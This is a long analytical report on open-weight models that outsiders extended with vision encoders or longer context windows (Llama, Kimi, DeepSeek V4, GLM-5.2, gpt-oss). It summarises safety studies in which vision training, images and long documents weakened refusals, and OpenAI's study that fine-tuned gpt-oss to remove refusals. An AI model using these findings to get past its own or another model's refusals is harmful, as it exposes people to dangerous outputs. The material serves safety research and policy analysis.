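Moonshot then fine-tuned K2.5 on text examples alone, and the model could still reason about images, which fits what Mistral and Alibaba had found. Afterward, Moonshot trained the model with reinforcement learning on both text and images.

Moonshot published red-team results for the text-only Kimi K2 but appears to have published no safety results for K2.5, for either text or images.

Moonshot has since released Kimi K2.6, K2.7 Code and K3. A user offers the encoder and projector of K2.7 Code as a separate download, *Kimi-K2.7-Code-vision*, and notes that their settings are identical to K2.6's. When Moonshot released a large model with vision, it also gave a good encoder to anyone who wanted to add vision to a competitor's model.

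### DeepSeek V4's million-token window

DeepSeek released previews of two V4 models on 24 April 2026, according to the consultancy Digital Applied. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and V4 Flash has 284 billion. Both have a context window of a million tokens, about eight times that of DeepSeek's previous models. The finished version of V4 Flash followed on 31 July and that of V4 Pro in August. The weights take up 167 gigabytes for V4 Flash and 893 gigabytes for V4 Pro, as Willison reported in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* (2026) and *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* (2026).

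DeepSeek V4's longer context is also a comparison case, because no community version of the earlier DeepSeek models with a comparable context window is known. DeepSeek changed how the model stores and searches text, so outsiders could not have produced the same result by editing a settings file.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes attention that merges the keys and values of every m neighbouring tokens into a single entry. Each query uses only the k entries that seem most relevant. If m were 4, a million tokens would become 250,000 entries, and each query would use a small selection of them. Other layers compress the text much more heavily. The model also keeps a short stretch of the most recent tokens uncompressed to preserve detail. According to Digital Applied, V4 Flash needs 10% of the computation and 7% of the stored keys and values that DeepSeek V3.2 needs at a million tokens.

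DeepSeek has also used YaRN, a technique that outsiders developed on Meta's models. In the later V4.1 Flash, YaRN extends a window of 65,536 tokens by a factor of 16, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. The compressed entries have their own RoPE base of 160,000 because each one covers several tokens, which puts neighbouring entries further apart.

DeepSeek appears to have published no safety test of the million-token window.

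### Vision for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash

Both V4 models handled only text at first. Within about a week of the preview, DeepSeek was testing an image mode in its own chatbot with a small group of users, according to Blockport's *DeepSeek adds image and video mode; V4 runs on four chips*. The mode used a model built on V4 Flash, according to SuanNi's *DeepSeek’s New Multimodal Paradigm Compresses Images 7,056×*. People who ran V4 Flash on their own machines did not get the image mode.

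The method for the first known outside version came from work on another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters. By 22 July 2026, the hosting company Baseten had given it vision with the encoder from Kimi K2.6. Baseten's *GLM 5.2 With Vision* describes training only a projector of about 50 million parameters, first on 66,000 images with short questions and answers. The model learned little for most of the first pass through the data. After about 900 steps, its error dropped sharply, apparently because the projector had learned to express image content in a form the language model could use.

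The model now answered questions about images but no longer reasoned before answering. Baseten used reinforcement learning to restore the reasoning, again adjusting only the projector. In the first four batches of 512 examples, the model never reasoned. In the fifth it did so once, and that one example made the behaviour more common from then on. The finished version scored 55% on MMMU-Pro, about the same as Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

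Baseten also found that the model identified Stephen Hawking from a photograph 26% of the time, although his name appears nowhere in its training examples. The encoder could evidently distinguish his face, the language model already had information about him, and the projector connected the two. Baseten presents this as a pleasant surprise, but it also raises a privacy concern, because a retrofit can identify people without being trained to, and testing GLM-5.2 on text could not have revealed this. Baseten mentions no safety tests.

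Z.ai, the developer of GLM, had described its own vision model three months earlier in *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026). Baseten was therefore early in adding vision to GLM-5.2, but not to the GLM line as a whole.

A developer at WebBrain, which makes AI agents that use web browsers, applied Baseten's recipe to DeepSeek V4 Flash. The company had found the model cheap and capable but needed it to read screenshots. *DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision NVFP4*, by a480, describes training a 40-million-parameter projector on 100,000 examples while keeping Kimi K2.6's encoder and the language model frozen. The result was online by 7 August.

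V4 Flash consists of many expert sub-networks, and in some of its layers the identity of a word determines which experts process it. Pieces of an image have no such identity, which was an obstacle specific to this model. The solution was to give image positions 64 fixed identities in rotation, so that the routing of text stayed the same.

This version works only at a basic level. a480 confirmed that it could answer two image prompts on the intended hardware, but warned that it was weak at reading small print and locating buttons on a screen. It had eight downloads on Hugging Face in a month. The model card includes no safety tests, and its only safety guidance is not to rely on the model alone for safety-critical automation.

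A second version, online by 12 August, connects the finished V4 Flash to the encoder from Kimi K3 through cross-attention, so text-only requests follow the same path as before. umans-ai's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731-Vision* reports 54.56% on MMMU and describes the model as a starting point for further training. The card lists 58.6% for the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL. The new version's language model is about 40 times as large, but with so little image training, its size did not make up for the weak link between text and vision. This card has no safety tests either.

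DeepSeek released its own experimental version, V4-Flash-Vision-Exp, on 21 August. SiliconANGLE reported in *DeepSeek debuts multimodal language model competitive with Opus 4.8* (2026) that it was available only through the company's paid service. DeepSeek later published the weights. The outside versions almost certainly did not prompt the release, because they were at most a few weeks older and DeepSeek had been testing its image mode since the spring.

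On launch day, 0rand (2026), a user of Nvidia's developer forum, predicted that DeepSeek had taught the language model itself to process images instead of just attaching an encoder. This was partly right, since the model has a separate 32-layer encoder but DeepSeek also continued training the combined model, according to its model card, which Unsloth's *DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision Exp* reproduces. Scores rose on six of seven text benchmarks and fell on the other.

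The exception, CyberGym, measures how well a model finds vulnerabilities in software. The vision model scored 75.3, compared with 76.7 for the text version and 78.3 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. DeepSeek lists finding vulnerabilities as an ordinary ability, although attackers need it too. The card has no safety section and no violation rate for text or images. It also doesn't report an MMMU score, so the official version's advantage over the community versions is hard to measure.

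In September, DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, a redesigned model that accepts images as standard and encodes each one as at most 1,024 tokens. DeepSeek added an adjustment for images to the part of the model that selects experts, which solved the routing problem that a480 had worked around. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) presents the model as a cheaper basis for agents that work on long tasks. Such agents are likely to read many screenshots and web pages that other people control.

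### Government evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, has evaluated several of these models, but its published results are about text. CAISI (2026) tested the preview of V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in hacking, programming, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models, whereas the benchmarks DeepSeek chose had suggested about two months. V4 Pro solved an estimated 32% of difficult hacking challenges, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5.

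V4 Pro could not accept images, so CAISI could not test it on them. CAISI could have tested the million-token window, but its evaluation describes no benchmark for long documents, only a limit on the total tokens the model could use in a task. The evaluation also contains no refusal rates. CAISI's results differed from DeepSeek's, which is a reason to be careful with DeepSeek's later claim, based on its own tests, that its vision model comes close to Opus 4.8.

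CAISI also evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a text-only reasoning model that preceded K2.5. It ran similar ability tests and measured how closely the model's answers follow the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that an earlier study of older, text-only DeepSeek models found security shortcomings and censorship.

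The UK AI Security Institute has no known published tests of image input or long context in Gemma 3, Kimi K2.5 or DeepSeek V4, but it doesn't publish all of its evaluations.

### Does model size explain who came first?

Outsiders who train only a small projector still need enough memory for the whole language model, because the training signal has to pass back through it. a480 could not use the compressed weights for this and had to convert them to 16-bit precision. The memory figures below therefore assume two bytes per parameter.

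| Text model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | Outside vision version | Developer's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 billion | 18 GB | September 2024 | December 2024 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 568 GB | by 7 August 2026 | 21 August 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 1,488 GB | by 22 July 2026 | none known for this model |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 2,080 GB | none known | early 2026 |

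The largest model in the table is the only one without a known outside version, so size may deter outsiders. But at least two groups added vision to GLM-5.2, which is not much smaller than Kimi K2. The second version, *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)*, uses Gemma 4's encoder and scores 52.0% on MMMU. Outsiders aren't always the first to add vision to small models either, as Alibaba's quick release of Qwen-VL showed.

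A model's size probably slows outsiders down. The first vision versions of Llama 3 8B appeared within two weeks, while the first known one of V4 Flash took more than three months. Training was cheap, at about $2,000 according to Daily News' *Giving DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision via a 40M-Parameter Connector*, though that is a brief summary of the project and a480's card does not list a price. Making the model, encoder and serving software work together was harder than the training.

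Model size has had a clearer effect on how outsiders add vision. Retraining all the weights with the usual methods takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or about 130 gigabytes for Llama 3 8B and nearly 12,000 for GLM-5.2. The LLaVA team retrained the whole of Llama 3 8B, whereas all four outside versions of GLM-5.2 and V4 Flash leave the language model frozen. Those four should therefore refuse requests without images as often as the original models. DeepSeek's own vision version may refuse at a different rate, because DeepSeek changed the language weights, and the company has published no new refusal rates.

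Large retrofits also need expensive hardware to run. The standard version of Baseten's model takes up about 757 gigabytes and requires eight data-centre processors, according to Baseten's *GLM-5.2-Vision (FP8)*, while the 27B Gemma 3 compresses to about 14 gigabytes and runs on a good home computer. But Baseten runs models for other companies and invites customers to contact it about using this one, so they don't need their own processors.

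## What independent safety tests found

Developers published few safety figures for vision and long inputs, so most of the evidence comes from university researchers. They found that vision training often makes a language model refuse fewer harmful requests, and that models answer safely much less often when given long documents, even if they officially support long contexts. In two tests that included both official vision models and community versions of related text models, the official models gave fewer harmful answers.

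### Refusals before and after vision training

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, gave language models the same text-only prompts before and after vision training, so any change in the answers came from the retrained language weights. The vision models were LLaVA-1.5, built on Vicuna, and MiniGPT-v2, built on Meta's 7B Llama 2 chat model.

The prompts came from two public collections. AdvBench has about 500 harmful instructions. XSTest has 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that sound harmful. The figures are the shares of prompts that each model answered, before and after vision training:

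| Text model and its vision version | Harmful, AdvBench | Harmful, XSTest | Harmless, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, LLaVA-1.5 7B | 3.3% → 6.5% | 9.5% → 26.5% | 74.0% → 91.2% |
| Vicuna 13B, LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.4% → 2.1% | 5.5% → 10.0% | 75.2% → 85.2% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B, MiniGPT-v2 | 0.0% → 19.0% | 3.0% → 16.5% | 68.4% → 88.8% |

The last column shows that the models became more willing to answer in general. This was partly an improvement, since Llama 2 Chat had refused to answer almost a third of the harmless questions. But the models also lost refusals that Meta had deliberately trained into Llama 2 Chat.

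Training with LoRA, which MiniGPT-v2 used, did not preserve refusals of harmful requests. A LoRA version of LLaVA-1.5 7B answered 10.6% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, more than the fully retrained model. The training data was partly responsible, as an automatic filter found 247 unsafe examples in it. When trained without those examples, both versions answered about 6%, still well above Vicuna's 3.3%.

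Zong and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of a list of stock phrases, so a change in wording could look like a change in behaviour. As a check, they rated the answers with Llama Guard, Meta's safety filter.

Zong and colleagues repaired the damage in less than an hour on two A100s by training LLaVA-1.5 7B on 2,000 images with safe answers and 5,000 ordinary examples. Before this, the model had answered 87.5% of harmful requests about harmless pictures and failed to reject 72.6% of harmful pictures. Afterwards, both rates were below 1%. Safety training on text alone left the rates at 85.1% and 56.6%, although it eliminated harmful answers to plain AdvBench prompts. Anyone able to train a vision model could probably make this repair, but they would need safety examples with images.

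*How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024) describes a similar experiment with the 7B Llama 2 chat model. Harmful answers to text prompts became more common as vision training went on, even though the training data were safe. The violation rate reached 96.2% on tests with images. The model's general helpfulness stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only ordinary benchmarks would have missed the problem.

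These experiments all retrained the language model, so their results don't apply to designs that freeze it, such as Llama 3.2 Vision.

### What happens when there is an image

An image can weaken a model's refusals even if the image is irrelevant. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) cites earlier findings that a blank picture can lead a model to answer a request it would refuse as text. The paper links this to the gap between a model's vectors for images and its vectors for words. Models with a larger gap were less safe. The gap appeared early in vision training and persisted through fine-tuning. Training that narrowed it improved LLaVA-1.5's safety by up to 16.3% on some tests.

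Newer official models differ in how they react to images. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL 7B refused 90.7% of harmful written requests without an image, but only 76.9% when a harmful image came with them. In about half of the cases where it switched from refusing to complying, it mentioned the image first. Qwen3-VL 2B became more likely to refuse, from 85.6% without an image to 88 to 99% with one, even when the image was blank. Alibaba may have changed its safety training between the two generations, but the models also differ in size.

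Harmful images rarely led to a refusal when the written question was harmless. That is not always a failure, because someone may have a good reason to ask what a dangerous object is.

The largest comparison of text and image prompts, *SafeMT* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), covers 17 models. It used 2,000 harmful questions with images and 8,000 longer conversations based on them. Every model except the 90B Llama 3.2 Vision gave safer answers to text-only questions than to questions with images. The 11B version also has Meta's frozen language weights but followed the general pattern, so those weights do not explain the exception.

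Vision models seem to retain refusal behavior learned from text. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) studies refusal directions, which are patterns in a model's internal activity associated with declining a request. It reports that directions found with text prompts alone also work for inputs with images, and that strengthening them makes vision models safer without further training. This suggests that the models can still refuse, but that images often fail to trigger the refusal.

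### Official and community models in the same tests

For Llama, the closest comparison comes from *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Each of its 2,241 prompts combines a harmless-sounding question with an image that makes it risky, so a model has to understand both. LLaVA-Llama3-8B, a community model, answered 10.5% of them safely. Meta's official Llama 3.2 Vision 11B answered 26.3% safely, but almost three quarters of its answers were still unsafe. The test is large enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the difference between the models.

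The result does not show why Meta's model did better. Meta's model is based on Llama 3.1, while the community model, judging by its name, is based on the earlier Llama 3. The two also differ in their vision components and training data.

Shi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Lingua-SafetyBench*, ran a much larger test, with 100,440 pairs of images and text in ten languages. In about half of the pairs, the text contains the harmful request and the image is harmless. In the rest, the danger is mainly in the image. The false refusal rates in the table are for English and Chinese:

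| Vision model | Violation rate, harmful text | Violation rate, harmful image | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 22.6% | 22.7% | 5.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 30.7% | 25.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2-VL, 2B and 7B | 69.8% | 37.4% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B and 7B | 55.2% | 37.5% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-VL, 2B to 8B | 33.3% | 29.1% | 1.4% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 50.2% | 30.0% | 1.3% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 68.4% | 43.4% | 1.0% |

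InternVL3.5 8B and MiniCPM-V 4.5 were developed outside Alibaba but use Qwen3 8B as their language model, so Qwen3-VL is their official counterpart. Qwen3-VL had a much lower violation rate than either when the text was harmful. When the danger was in the image, it was safer than MiniCPM-V and about as safe as InternVL. The official 8B model may be safer than the table shows, because the Qwen3-VL figures are averages that include smaller models, and Shi and colleagues found that larger Qwen models tend to be safer.

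The gap on harmful text could mean that the outside developers' training weakened Qwen3's refusals, as happened with Llama 2. But Shi and colleagues did not test Qwen3 itself, and a developer who starts from base weights starts with a model that rarely refuses.

The official models also differ greatly from one another. Qwen's average violation rate fell from 53.8% for Qwen2-VL to 46.5% for Qwen2.5-VL and 31.3% for Qwen3-VL. Llama 3.2 Vision had the lowest violation rates but also the most needless refusals. InternVL3.5, which outside developers built, did better than Alibaba's own Qwen2.5-VL on both kinds of harmful prompt.

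A low violation rate can also mean that a model failed to understand the request. When the danger was in the image, the models gave harmful answers 34.4% of the time in English and Chinese and 31.7% in other languages. Shi and colleagues attribute this partly to the models misreading images. If so, violations could become more common as the models get better at reading images in those other languages.

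SafeMT includes another related pair, InternVL2.5-78B and Qwen2.5-VL 72B, but its analysis focuses on conversation length. Harmful answers generally became more common as conversations grew longer.

No study appears to compare a text model with both a community vision version and the official one. Such a study could use the Llama 3.1 8B chat model, the official 11B vision model based on it, and a LLaVA-style model built from the same 8B weights. All three would receive the same harmful and harmless text prompts. The two vision models would then be tested twice more, once with a blank image added to each prompt and once with the harmful part moved into an image. This would distinguish a loss of the text model's refusals from a failure to extend them to images.

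### Long documents

Two papers called *LongSafety* tested model safety on long inputs. For the later one, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had workers collect web documents about subjects such as fraud, self-harm and racial bias. For each document, the workers wrote three instructions that might lead to a harmful answer, and the researchers kept the one most likely to produce one. The 1,543 documents average 5,424 words.

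Each of 16 models received the instruction alone, then with the document. In the long version, the instruction came once before the document and once after it, and the model passed only if both answers were safe. These are the shares of cases with safe results:

| Model | Instruction alone | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.6% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.6% | 19.1% |
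| Qwen2.5 72B | 72.2% | 31.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% |

On short instructions, Llama 3.1 8B was about 35 percentage points safer than Mistral 7B, but with documents included, its lead shrank to one point. Meta had published long-input safety results only for its 405B model, and those results did not indicate how badly the 8B model would do.

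The scoring exaggerates the decline, because a long case needs two safe answers and a short one needs only one, but it can't explain the whole decline. Llama 3.1 8B gave two safe answers in 13.4% of long cases. If documents made no difference and the model answered safely 74.2% of the time in each position, that figure would be at least 48.4%, even if no case had two unsafe answers.

Some instructions also make little sense without the document, such as one that asks the model to rewrite an article to claim that all wars are just. A model that asks for the missing text would probably count as safe. However, rewriting and summarising make up less than a quarter of the cases, and safety also fell on the other tasks.

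The average document was roughly 7,400 tokens long and would have fitted into the original Llama 3's 8,192-token window. Safety can therefore deteriorate at lengths that don't require an extended window.

To test whether content or length was responsible, Lu and colleagues compared relevant documents with unrelated ones and with random words of the same length. Relevant documents produced the least safe answers, but for the Llama models the differences were small, and safety kept falling as the text grew longer. GPT-4o's safety fell sharply with the first 500 words and then changed little. A standing instruction to put safety first raised the safety scores of Llama 3.1 8B from 13.4% to 84.4% and Qwen2.5 7B from 19.1% to 75.8%. People who run a downloaded model can easily leave out such an instruction.

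*LongSafety* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used multiple-choice questions instead. Its 1,000 items average 41,900 tokens, but the researchers cut any over 32,000 to that length. Most questions have four options, only one of which both recognises the danger and responds safely, so guessing would score about 25%.

They then trained the models on long documents with safe answers, using a collection of 17,000 examples. The table gives their scores on the long test and on SALAD-Bench, a set of short prompts designed to get around refusals:

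| Model | Long test, before → after | Short test, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.2% → 50.6% | 5.9% → 27.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.8% → 52.2% | 7.4% → 40.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.4% → 66.5% | 7.3% → 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36.7% → 42.8% | 12.7% → 47.3% |

The training took 1,000 steps of eight examples each, and most of the improvement came in the first 400. Scores on general tests stayed about the same or rose. A group that can lengthen a model's context window could probably manage this much safety training too.

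Huang and colleagues conclude that combining short safety examples with general long-text training is not enough, but their results support a weaker claim. When they removed the long documents from their safety examples and mixed in ordinary long-text data, Llama 3.1 8B reached 50.4%, compared with 54.5% with the documents included. Qwen2.5 7B reached 59.1% without the documents and 63.7% with them. The short examples achieved more than 60% of the gain for both models, although the ordinary long-text data may have contributed.

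The two papers seem to disagree about length. Lu and colleagues found that Llama became steadily less safe as documents grew, whereas Huang and colleagues measured 43.2% for Llama 3.1 8B at 32,000 tokens, 48.8% at 64,000 and 49.3% at 128,000. But these lengths appear to be limits on the input, and because the documents average 41,900 tokens, raising the limit would hardly change many of them. Huang and colleagues also started at 32,000 tokens, by which point most of the decline that Lu and colleagues measured would already have happened. Choosing a safe answer from a list is also easier than writing one, so a model could pass one test and fail the other.

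Neither paper tested a community long-context version such as Gradient's, so they do not show whether official versions are safer. Researchers could compare them directly by testing the original Llama 3 8B, Gradient's version and Llama 3.1 8B on documents short enough for all three, then testing the two long-context models on longer documents.

### Judges, prompts and dangerous capability

Most of these studies used language models to judge the answers. In human checks, the judge was right 89% of the time for Zhu and colleagues and 92% for Lu and colleagues, and it matched human judgments 93% of the time for Shi and colleagues. Errors of this size can't produce a fall from 74% to 13%, but they make differences of a few points unreliable. Shi and colleagues repeated their main analysis with Alibaba's Qwen-Guard as the judge. The violation rates for Qwen3-VL were only about one point lower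 than with GPT-5 as the judge, so there was little sign of bias towards Alibaba's models.

The results also depend on what counts as a harmful answer. In *SafeMT*, Zhu and colleagues counted medical, legal and financial answers as unsafe if they lacked a statement that they were not professional advice, so a violation can be anything from a missing disclaimer to instructions for a crime.

Models can pass many image safety tests without using the image. Hu and colleagues examined four existing collections and found that in nearly every harmful image-text pair, the text alone was harmful. After safety training on text, LLaVA-1.5 7B gave safe answers to over 95% of the prompts in three such collections. Training with images worked better on VLSBench, where the text doesn't reveal the harm.

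A model can appear safe with one set of prompts and unsafe with another. Qwen2-VL 7B gave safe answers to between 77% and 87% of the prompts in those older collections, but harmful answers to 60.5% of the English prompts with harmful text in *Lingua-SafetyBench*. Llama 3.2 Vision 11B was the safest of the smaller models in that benchmark but came last in *REVEAL* (2025), which tested multi-turn conversations, and produced harmful content in 16.6% of them. A single test is therefore weak evidence that an official version is safer than a community one.

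None of these results measures how dangerous the models are. Shi and colleagues found the highest violation rates for physical harm, malware and illegal activity, and their judge rated the worst model's answers about 4.2 out of 5 for severity. But the judge rated only the text, and the researchers did not check whether the malware ran or the instructions worked. A refusal also doesn't show that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, and measuring what vision or long context adds would take an uplift study.

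## What safety policies and EU rules say about later modification

Some AI developers publish safety policies, such as Google's Frontier Safety Framework, that set out which severe risks they test for and what results would stop a release. Since April 2026, Meta's policy has covered further training of released weights by outsiders. OpenAI had already tested this kind of training on its gpt-oss models in 2025. The EU's AI Act places duties on some people who modify a model, but in practice only on those who use a great deal of computing power.

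### Meta's policy of February 2025

Meta's first Frontier AI Framework covered only its most advanced models and two kinds of risk, cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Meta (2025) committed not to release a model that gave significant help with certain attack scenarios unless the company could first reduce the risk to a moderate level.

Meta planned to test each model with the tools and scaffolding an attacker could obtain, taking into account the attacker's money and computing power. Scaffolding is software that lets a model use tools or work through a task in many steps. The main text of Meta's policy doesn't mention outsiders training the weights further, attaching a vision encoder or lengthening the context window.

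In one of Meta's biological scenarios, people with little training carry out complex laboratory work. Meta lists interpreting scientific data, "e.g. images or datasets", among the abilities a model would need for this. A text-only model lacks part of that ability when Meta tests it, even if outsiders could add it within weeks, as they did with Llama 3.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released two text-only open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a rigorous risk assessment should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model".

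*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI played the part of an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, using the same reinforcement learning software that it uses for its own reasoning models.

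Wallace and colleagues easily removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, while its scores on difficult science questions held up. The effect was clearest on a set of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so testing only that version would have shown almost nothing about what the weights could do. After the training, the model scored higher than the experts, who got about 20%.

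To improve gpt-oss's performance in biology, Wallace and colleagues trained it to search the web and gave it several collections of biology questions. They also had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into laboratory protocols, and trained gpt-oss to find them. They compared the trained model with o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

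The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four main biology tests and lower on the other three. It generally outperformed the other open-weight models, mostly by small margins. In further tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. OpenAI had not given the competing models the same malicious training, so the real gap may be smaller.

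The training helped much less with hacking. After practice on 264 challenges, the model improved slightly on professional-level ones, but the gain was within the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, no model succeeded without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time poorly and giving up too early.

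OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model did not reach the High level in either area, and OpenAI released the weights. Wallace and colleagues warn against judging each release only by how much it adds, because a series of small steps could eventually produce a dangerous open-weight model.

The study covered further training, web browsing and command-line tools, but Wallace and colleagues did not attach a vision encoder or lengthen the context window. They list large-scale extra pre-training and more elaborate scaffolding among the changes that might have made the model more capable.

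The lack of vision also affected one of the tests. The original VCT, a test of problems in virology laboratories, uses images from real laboratory work, and experts average only 22% on it. Because gpt-oss cannot read images, OpenAI used 101 questions that don't need them. That was a sensible way to test the released model, but the score doesn't measure how a version with vision would do on the questions that need images.

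### Vision versions of gpt-oss

Outsiders had added vision to gpt-oss by September 2025. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternVL team combined the 20B model with its own vision encoder, according to its model card, *InternVL3_5-GPT-OSS-20B-A4B-Preview*. In *Well-Formed, Ill-Grounded*, Chou, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the result with an InternVL model built on Qwen3 and found areas where the gpt-oss version fell short.

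Later versions needed far fewer resources. In February 2026, a solo developer announced *GPT-OSS-20B-Vision* (2026), an early preview trained for three and a half days on one small Nvidia computer. Another project, *gpt-oss-vl-exp* by the user NotHereNorThere, cost about $20. It connects Google's SigLIP 2 encoder to the 20B model through a two-layer adapter and uses small LoRA matrices to adjust the language model's attention. The developer trained 24.5 million parameters, or 0.12% of the total.

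That model can read a name off a classroom whiteboard, but it has described an orange cat as a pig. It got about 40% of 24 test questions right, and its maker says it "sees the gist, misses the details miserably". The larger gpt-oss model also has a vision version, autotrust's *vision-gpt-oss-120b*, which leaves the language model frozen and scores 43.7% on MMMU, the college-level test with pictures. LLaVA-NeXT reached 41.7% in 2024 with a language model of only 8 billion parameters. Neither the first model's card nor autotrust's includes a safety test.

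OpenAI appears not to have released a version of gpt-oss that reads images. The hobby project's weak results suggest that leaving vision out of OpenAI's study has made little practical difference so far, especially since better open-weight vision models were already available. But the project is poor evidence of what the attacker in that study could do, because that attacker could spend at least 50,000 times as much.

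### Meta's policy of April 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the earlier policy in April 2026. If Meta is considering releasing a model's weights, it commits to first training the model in the dangerous subjects to estimate the most it could do, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It will also test its safeguards against people who can continue training the model.

When a model exceeds the moderate risk level, Meta wants evidence that its safeguards work. Its example is a biology test on which at least 80% of responses must be safe under normal conditions and at least 40% under each of a set of typical attacks. OpenAI's further training almost eliminated refusals, so refusal training alone would probably not meet this standard for an open-weight model above the moderate risk level.

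The new policy is also less strict about high-risk models. Meta's rule for them was "Do not release" and is now "Deploy with mitigations". Under the old policy, Meta could already lower a model's risk and then release it, so the practical change may be smaller than the change in wording.

Meta also promises to publish a preparedness report, which sets out its risk assessment and test results, in certain cases:

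- It releases a new frontier model trained from scratch.
- It updates a released model with substantially more computing power, or the model crosses a risk threshold.
- It changes a released model in a way that materially increases its abilities in the risk areas. Meta's examples include new tools and new types of input, such as vision or audio.

A model with smaller changes keeps the original model's risk rating. Meta will also update a published report if something materially changes its risk assessment, such as a move from closed to open release.

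All of these cases concern Meta's own releases. Meta does not promise a new assessment when someone else adds vision to its weights, but the general commitment to update a report after a material change in circumstances could cover a serious case.

| Change to a model | Policy of February 2025 | Policy of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Further training by outsiders | not mentioned | Meta tests for it before releasing weights |
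| Tools and scaffolding | Meta takes them into account | Meta takes them into account |
| New type of input | image interpretation is an example of a relevant ability | new report if Meta adds it and it materially increases risky abilities |
| Longer context window | not mentioned | not among the examples that lead to a new report |

Meta's safety policy mentions context length once, in its rules for testing agents. Meta will let the agents use tokens up to the maximum context length, or until more tokens no longer help. That maximum is presumably the official one, so the rule wouldn't cover a context window that outsiders later extended to eight times that length.

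The policy also applies only to "Frontier AI". A model qualifies if Meta trained it with at least 10^26 operations, or if it is likely to match or exceed certain more capable models in the risk areas. The largest Llama 3.1 model used only about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Muse Glimmer, which Meta described as weaker than other open models, probably doesn't qualify either. Small models like it are the easiest for outsiders to extend, so Meta's strongest commitment on modification excludes many of the models people are most likely to modify.

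### When a modifier has duties under EU law

The AI Act assigns most duties for a general-purpose AI model to its provider, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. Providers have to document the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, the provider must also assess and reduce severe risks.

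The European Commission (2025) published guidelines on these rules in July 2025. Someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

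This wording leaves some doubt about vision, because image input changes what a model can do even if an adapter adds it with almost no computing power. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes the assessment as case by case, which would leave room to treat such an adapter as a significant change. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* is firmer, stating that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed the one-third threshold. Since the Commission enforces these rules, its reading is probably the better guide.

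The community retrofits in the earlier cases were far below the threshold. The table compares them with some of the developers' own extensions, using processor time or training tokens as a rough measure of computing power:

| Modified model | Extra training | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient's million-token Llama 3 8B | 1,600 processor hours | about 0.1% |
| YaRN versions of Llama 2 | about 2 billion tokens | about 0.1% |
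| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 246,000 processor hours | about 17% |
| Llama 2 Long | 400 billion tokens | about 20% |
| Kimi K2.5 | about 15 trillion tokens | about 100% |

Meta and Moonshot made the last three, so they would be the providers anyway. If outsiders had done the same work, only Kimi K2.5 would have exceeded the one-third threshold. A user who lengthens Qwen's context window by replacing a settings file does no training.

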